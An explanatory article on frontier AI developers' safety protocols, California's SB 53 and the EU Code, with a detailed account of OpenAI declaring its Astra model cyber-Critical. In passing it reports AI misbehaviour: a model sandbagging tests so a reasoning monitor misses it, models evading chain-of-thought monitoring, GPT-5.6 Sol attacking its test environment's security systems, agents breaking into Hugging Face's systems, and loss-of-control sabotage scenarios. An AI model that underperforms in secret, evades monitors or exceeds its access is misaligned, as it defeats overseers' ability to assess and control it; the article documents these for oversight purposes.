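# Safety protocols of frontier AI developers and the effects of publishing them

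## Frontier AI developers and the safety documents they write

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming or analysing images. The best-known frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many frontier developers publish a safety protocol, also called a frontier safety framework, which sets out how they will test new models for the ability to cause a disaster and what they will do if they find it. Developers began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to write one, post it online and comply with it.

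### Who counts as a frontier developer

A "frontier" model usually means one of the best models of the moment, so a model can lose that status without changing. A law needs a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before it pays for training. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one that was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. Only "large" frontier developers must publish a safety protocol, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million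 in the previous calendar year.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, because better training methods can make a small model as capable as an older, larger one. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after. The European Union sets lower thresholds and lets officials designate smaller models directly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

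### The dangers the documents cover

Safety protocols leave out most of what people worry about with AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

California's legislators set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, without giving a numerical threshold, and in a footnote it declines to adopt any statutory definition. A model-assisted attack that killed sixty people would meet California's threshold but might fall well short of Anthropic's definition.

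Nearly every protocol discusses chemical and biological weapons. Developers fear that a model will give a person with ordinary scientific training enough help to make a known weapon, or help a well-funded team design a new one that it lacks the expertise to design itself. Anthropic describes a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Many developers also include radiological and nuclear weapons and call the whole group CBRN.

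Cyberattack is the least hypothetical of the dangers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute periodically grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's protocol.

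Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and evades their attempts to correct it. Anthropic's policy describes a scenario in which a company comes to rely on AI systems for much of its own work and gives them wide access to sensitive assets, and the systems then commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic thinks the near-term risk is greatest inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

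Automated AI research is on the list for a different reason, since the research itself harms nobody. Anthropic worries that if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, all the other dangers could develop very quickly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly treats strong research ability as something that could reduce society's overall capacity to manage AI risks.

### Protocols, system cards, risk reports and model specifications

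Developers publish several kinds of safety document, and news coverage often confuses them. Suppose a new model might help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's safety protocol states in advance what the developer will do about such a model. The system card reports how the model did on the relevant tests. A risk report argues whether the danger that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable. The model specification describes how the model should respond when somebody asks how to make the weapon.

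A safety protocol contains the standing rules, which apply to every model within its scope. In its framework, which is typical, Google DeepMind names the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk and describes the safeguards it will consider when a model reaches one. It also commits to assessing a new frontier model against these levels before the first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. The rules can change. In *Published company policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

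A system card concerns one model or product, and the developer normally publishes it at release. OpenAI issued one in early 2025 for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's judgment that models of this kind, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. In OpenAI's protocol, meaningful help to novices marks a "High" biological capability, and OpenAI undertakes not to release a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Readers therefore need the protocol to see that the card refers to a specific threshold and is not just expressing general concern. California's law also connects the two documents by requiring large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model,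 which they may do in the system card.

The risk report is the newest of these documents. Anthropic made it a requirement in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic acknowledges that its Risk Reports overlap substantially with its system cards, but they are due every three to six months rather than at each model release, and each covers all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed at the time, along with some it uses only internally. While a system card can list test scores without drawing an overall conclusion, Anthropic commits to estimating in each Risk Report the risk that remains after its safeguards, and to explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify that risk.

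Model specifications describe how a model should behave, while safety protocols describe what the company should do. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. These documents cover matters such as which requests the model should refuse and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. A model's departure from its specification means something went wrong in training, but a company that departs from its protocol has broken a promise and, in California, may have broken the law. The two kinds of document are sometimes connected. For example, Anthropic plans to keep logs of its critical development work and have AI systems search them for problems, including training processes or data inconsistent with the constitution.

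Developers now write one more type of document in response to the new laws, the compliance framework, which is meant to satisfy particular statutes. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match the requirements of California and the European Union, and stated that its older protocol "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document. One company can therefore have two documents in force that both look to an outsider like its safety protocol but differ in their definitions and legal weight.

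### Names and numbers

Developers have never agreed on a title. METR's December 2025 survey found twelve companies with a published protocol, under twelve different names.

| Developer | Title of the protocol | Dangers covered, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | CBRN weapons, automated AI research, cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |
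| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattack, automated AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control, misuse (for instance biochemical weapons) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons |
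| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological weapons, cyberattack |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes, insecure code |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use (including CBRN and cyber weapons), loss of control |
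| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattack, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination |

The documents' titles don't reliably indicate their contents. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is its safety protocol, while OpenAI's document of the same name is its compliance framework. "Frontier AI framework" is both Meta's title and the generic term in California's statute. The table also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but Anthropic has rewritten its policy since METR's survey. The July 2026 version has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattack.

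Other counts roughly agree with METR's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks, also covers twelve developers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different measure and counts twelve companies that published or updated a protocol during 2025.

METR applied no compute test when it counted twelve documents, so the figure is not a count of frontier developers. Its list includes Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and Cohere, whose protocol is mostly about everyday misuse and faulty output. Some prominent developers are missing. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a METR list from about the same time, names six organisations that had promised, at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul or later, to publish a protocol and had not done so, among them the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu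 AI, now Z.ai. Little had changed by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. Of the nine companies it graded, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no published protocol, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

### From voluntary policies to law

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first protocol that September. OpenAI (2023) followed with a beta version on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its own protocol on 17 May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies made the Seoul promise. Adoption then sped up. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the protocols known by November 2025 were announced that year. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December.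 SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and by June Illinois had approved a similar bill.

### Two claims about publication

Lawmakers now rely heavily on publication. CSIS compared nine frontier AI bills, codes and proposals and found only four obligations common to them all, one of which was publishing the safety protocol, with redactions if necessary. Stronger measures have fared worse. None of the newer state bills requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement that helped make an earlier California bill so controversial.

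Arguments for relying on publication are often brief. Staff of the California State Assembly, in their analysis of SB 53, described transparency as the bill's means of ensuring both safety and accountability. In the act, legislators declared that "greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust", but did not elaborate. Evidence could support or undermine their claims.

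One question is whether publishing a safety protocol makes a developer more accountable. A developer is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. A public protocol helps with the explaining, since it gives outsiders a text to hold the company to. It is less certain that a protocol helps anyone judge the explanation or impose consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that many commitments are so vague that readers have trouble telling whether a company has kept them.

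The other is about competitiveness, since publication could plausibly help or harm the developers that do it. A company that publishes may earn the trust of customers and regulators, but it may also give away information or commit itself to precautions that its rivals skip. Anthropic changed its policy over this last concern. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did. In the current version, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now presents its most demanding precautions as recommendations for the whole industry instead of its own commitments.

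California lets frontier AI developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the safety documents they publish, if they describe what they removed and why. These redactions make publishing less risky for the company, but they may also remove the details an outsider would need to judge the documents.

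## What a safety protocol contains

Most safety protocols consist largely of conditional promises that if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the developer will take stated precautions before going any further. In its Preparedness Framework, whose current version dates from 15 April 2025, OpenAI promises that if a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems from start to finish, the company will put robust safeguards in place before releasing it. This if-then form lets a company commit itself early, without having to predict when the dangerous ability will arrive or taking precautions that its present models don't need.

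Keeping such a promise takes several steps. The developer names a way in which a model could cause severe harm and describes the threshold of ability at which that harm becomes realistic. It tests its models for that ability at set times. If a model has it, the developer applies safeguards, and someone decides whether training or release may go ahead. The developer then records the decision and periodically revises the protocol. The wording of each step matters because a company that judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold controls when its promise applies.

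### The nine common elements

In its December 2025 survey, METR also identified nine elements that recur across the twelve protocols. The examples below come from OpenAI's protocol, one of the six that contained all nine.

| Element | Protocols that include it, of 12 | Example from OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | "High" self-improvement: the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would |
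| Security of model weights | 11 | Only staff whose work requires it can reach the weights, using multi-factor authentication |
| Safeguards at release | 12 | Software blocks unsafe requests, and OpenAI bans users who break its rules |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | No release at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
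| Drawing out full capability in tests | 7 | OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Automated tests before every release that the framework covers |
| Accountability | 12 | Any employee can report a suspected violation |
| Updating the protocol | 12 | A review at least once a year |

METR counted an element as present if a protocol addressed it at all, so a firm rule and a loose intention count equally. It also uses "accountability" for any planned oversight, inside or outside the company, even if the overseers can't impose consequences. The least common element, drawing out a model's full capability, appears in only seven protocols. Its omission is worrying because a model could cross a threshold undetected if the tests underestimate it.

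### Choosing the dangers and setting the thresholds

Developers begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could plausibly lead to a disaster. It describes who would misuse the model, what stops them now, and what the model would add. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something that people could not already bring about with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy once it has begun.

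These criteria exclude some serious problems. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it removed political persuasion, which it now handles through its usage rules and other policies. It also dropped the threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, despite their potential for catastrophe, and listed them for further research instead, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

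Each of the three remaining dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself) has two thresholds. At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing risk. At the Critical level, it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. In biology, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human help. For most High capabilities, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release. Critical capabilities also require safeguards during development, because thieves, malicious insiders or the model itself could do harm before any customer has access.

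OpenAI states these thresholds in words, as do most developers. Microsoft's framework, as METR excerpted it in December 2025, rates a model High for weapons if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a scientific education who wants to make a known weapon. Microsoft argues that stating thresholds in words offers flexibility while the methods for assessing these risks are still immature. But somebody has to decide what "meaningful" means, and two careful people could disagree about the same test results.

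xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went the other way and set thresholds by benchmark score. In the version that METR excerpted, xAI accepts the biological and chemical risk of releasing a model if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal test. For loss of control, xAI uses a benchmark that compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie. The model passes if it is dishonest less than half the time.

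A score is easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", but it can measure the wrong thing. xAI's weapons test shows how often a model answers, which depends on how well xAI has trained it to refuse. It doesn't show how much the model could help somebody who got past the refusals. The weakness of the honesty test is its pass mark, which a model could meet while lying under pressure 49% of the time.

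OpenAI combines the two approaches. It describes the threshold in words, but also gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level described. The final decision also reflects what the framework calls "holistic judgment", so OpenAI might conclude that a model with a higher score hasn't reached that level, for example because the test was flawed.

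### Testing for full ability

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests any agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. New tests may also be necessary when OpenAI changes how it offers an existing model. For example, if it published a model's weights, anyone could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the earlier test results would no longer be reliable. If automated tests are inconclusive, OpenAI can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

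A test of a dangerous ability has to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Developers train their public models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a model that refuses scores zero, just like one that doesn't know the answer. But an attacker might get round the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into helping. So OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the company's best supporting software, a practice researchers call elicitation.

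Refusals can make a large difference to a model's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, includes a 60-question test of the practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The model's real ability lies between the two figures, and OpenAI used the higher one.

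Even good elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, as OpenAI acknowledges, because users may later find better ways of working with the model. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of those from Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra sandbagging in secret. Astra was following instructions, and it didn't hide what it was doing when OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Still, every capability threshold relies on test results, and this experiment makes it harder to trust a low score from a strong model.

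### Deciding which safeguards are enough

Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI plans safeguards against malicious users and against misalignment, where the model pursues something its developers did not intend. For malicious users, OpenAI might argue that they cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, it might argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it misbehaving, or that it lacks the access it would need to do damage. Separate security controls protect the model's weights from theft.

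OpenAI's staff write up the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which should cover the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk remains. The test for release is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI doesn't define that phrase as a probability or as the number of hours an attacker should need to break through. It sets a performance target for each safeguard, but chooses the targets case by case and doesn't list them in the framework.

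*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's critical review of the 2025 version, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the safeguards, but less so about the rest of the document. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI ran tests before a release or published its reasons, but without a stated level of risk they can't show that the safeguards fell short of the promise. OpenAI would presumably reply that many of these techniques still need research, as it admits in the framework, and that a fixed checklist would soon be out of date.

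OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

### Who decides

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the Safeguards Report. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, ask for more research, or recommend release with or without further safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

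The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework contains no other formal check on the chief executive. If the tests are inconclusive and the board doesn't step in, the person who runs the business decides whether the company's most valuable new product is safe enough to sell. That person may well decide carefully, but the protocol does little to ensure it.

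OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it publishes the test results, its reasons for going ahead and, if the model is at the High level or above, a description of the safeguards, though it may redact details. For changes to the framework, as for decisions about models, the advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides.

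### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to release

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply these rules at the Critical level for the first time. The danger was cyberattack. A model meets the Critical threshold for cyber if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

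A hardened system is one whose owners have added strong protections. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, which makes it especially dangerous because no fix exists. OpenAI worries that one person with a model that can develop zero-day exploits against hardened systems could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

On 7 August, after a few days of promising but preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The framework requires extra safeguards even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, so the company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security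 requirements.

The framework's rule for Critical models is stricter than that. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The main reason was a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test.

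It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so one could argue that the duty to halt had not begun. One could also argue that the August controls were the Critical standard that the framework requires, in which case work that met them could continue. Both arguments are defensible, but the published framework details security controls only for the High level, so outsiders have nothing to compare the August measures with.

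By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI gave the perfect score little weight because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, OpenAI found, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that one successfully. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than its predecessor on these, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

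The most direct evidence came from two longer trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. In the first, Astra used source code and a broad instruction to break into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra within 12 hours found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain privileges it should not have had.

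One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited these findings. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading even though it was more expensive.

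Astra's biology results needed just as much interpretation. The model passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests for the High level, but OpenAI suspected that two of the three had become too easy to be informative. It treated Astra as High anyway, as a precaution. Astra fell short on each of four tests for the Critical level. On one, which asked it to predict how well variants of a harmless virus would assemble, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says three of them were difficult to set; it relied on internal discussion and surveys of outside experts. Its rating of "High but not Critical" in biology is therefore more a reasonable estimate than a measurement. Anthropic's staff face the same kind of decision when a model has passed the first of the company's two weapons thresholds and may be approaching the second.

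OpenAI placed Astra below High in the third category, self-improvement. Astra found the cause of 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, still below the indicative threshold.

### Astra's safeguards and the limits on access

In the announcement that designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI also judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI had trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test whether Astra would misbehave without being prompted to, OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking tasks with a shortcut available, which was to attack the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried the shortcut, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried it in 56% of the tests.

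OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most dangerous abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted people who defend computer systems. OpenAI found that, on tasks that involved writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

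One safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning as well as in its actions, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in that reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, that models like Astra could evade this kind of monitoring under adversarial conditions, such as when a tester instructs them to. It also reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI's leadership had to weigh this improvement in behaviour against the less reliable monitoring, and the framework has no formula for doing so. The advisory group made its recommendation, and the leadership approved the launch on the basis of an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI gave the public a summary that left out details that might help attackers.

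The last step, revising the protocol, lagged behind the others. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the framework and saying it needed a broader approach. Two weeks later, it declared Astra Critical under the 2025 definition and did not mention a new version in the announcement.

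## How far safety protocols are standardised

OpenAI judged Astra by a definition it had written itself. If Google DeepMind had built the same model, it would have applied its one critical level for cyber, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic would have had no cyber threshold to apply.

Frontier developers now largely agree on the contents of a safety protocol. They share an outline of the procedure but carry it out differently, and they have no common limit on acceptable risk. In car safety, the three equivalent standards would require every manufacturer to publish a crash-test report with the same headings, drive its cars into the same barrier at the same speed, and keep the force on a dummy's head below the same limit.

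### General standards and industry reports

The protocols have similar contents mostly because developers imitated one another. METR's list of common elements describes what companies had already chosen to write. Several bodies have also published guidance that developers can use, but most of it is for AI in general.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four parts are govern (set policies and assign responsibility for risk), map (work out what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure (test the system and track the risks) and manage (decide which risks to deal with first and how). NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. In 2024 it added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks, including help with chemical,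 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but has no threshold at which a developer should stop.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is stricter in that an organisation can fail it. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, select controls, justify leaving out any listed in the standard's annex, and audit itself. An outside auditor can then certify the system. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. A certificate is evidence that a company makes decisions about risk in an orderly way, but two certified companies could still make opposite decisions about the same model.

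The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published technical reports specifically on frontier safety protocols. They cover how to classify risks and set thresholds, test for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Google DeepMind lists them among the work that informed its framework. The reports are only advice, and each company sets its own thresholds.

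### The European Code as a template

The most detailed common procedure is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it, which gives them a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. A signatory with a new flagship model has ten commitments to meet:

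1. It writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes its risk tiers, the safeguards it expects to need at each tier, and when it expects its models to reach a higher one. It gives the document to the EU's AI Office and reviews it at least once a year.
2. It identifies the severe risks that the model could pose. Every signatory must consider CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, look for further risks, and write scenarios of how the harm could come about.
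3. It analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. It continues to collect evidence after release.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they aren't, it must reduce them before going ahead.
5. It applies safety measures, such as filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, or giving access in stages.
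6. It protects the model's weights against a stated set of attackers, who must include insiders.
7. It sends the AI Office a Model Report with the results, its reasons for going ahead, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.
8. It makes particular people responsible for managing the risks and gives them adequate resources.
9. It tracks serious incidents and reports them to the authorities.
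10. It keeps records, and publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework centres on much the same sequence. The company identifies risks, assesses what the model could do without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether to accept it. OpenAI tests every release that its framework covers, but Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has new abilities that could undermine the earlier judgment. An upgrade might therefore get a full round of tests at OpenAI but a lighter check at Google DeepMind.

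The largest gap in the common procedure is in the fourth commitment. Signatories must describe their risk tiers in measurable terms, usually as levels of capability, but they choose the tiers and write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains this freedom by acknowledging that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge".

The three companies are converging on the form in which they justify their decisions. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, when a model reaches one of the company's critical levels. For future models, Anthropic now describes the "strong argument" that a developer should be able to make, instead of writing fixed lists of controls. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring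 structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

### Formal standards in late 2026

Formal standards bodies have so far concentrated on AI other than frontier models. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The organisations released a draft on quality management for public comment in October 2025 and were aiming to have the main set of standards ready by the end of 2026. These standards will not specify when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. The act lets frontier developers rely on the Code until a European standard for their models exists.

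The international bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001 added two documents in 2025, one on assessing an AI system's effects on people and one for the auditors who issue certificates. Like ISO/IEC 42001, both apply to AI of every kind. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a 1 December article from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, describes proposals in which the heads of OpenAI still treated common safety standards for the most powerful models as something to be created.

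### Three companies' thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research, so comparing these thresholds is a good way to test whether developers agree on acceptable risk.

| Developer and level | What the threshold is | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Security, monitoring and alignment work; outside review of the Risk Report if the public version omits important evidence; delay only in certain competitive situations |
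| OpenAI, High | The effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards at a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security level 3 or other security judged adequate; a safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |
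| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it, or other security judged adequate; the same duty to make a safety case |

If each company found that its models had tripled the pace of AI progress for six months, with human scientists still directing the work, and expected the pace to keep rising, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, which requires only a doubling. Google DeepMind would probably have reached its acceleration level, which requires progress to accelerate "substantially" but gives no figure. OpenAI would probably rate the models High, since the speed-up would be below the fivefold increase that counts as Critical. It would need strong security but could continue developing them.

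If the pace rose to six times the old one, OpenAI would have to halt further development, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic would not automatically have to stop. Google DeepMind requires its safety case for external release and high-risk internal use, and explicitly exempts further development. Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show that its own risks are contained, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. If a less careful rival were close behind, Anthropic's policy would leave the decision open, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

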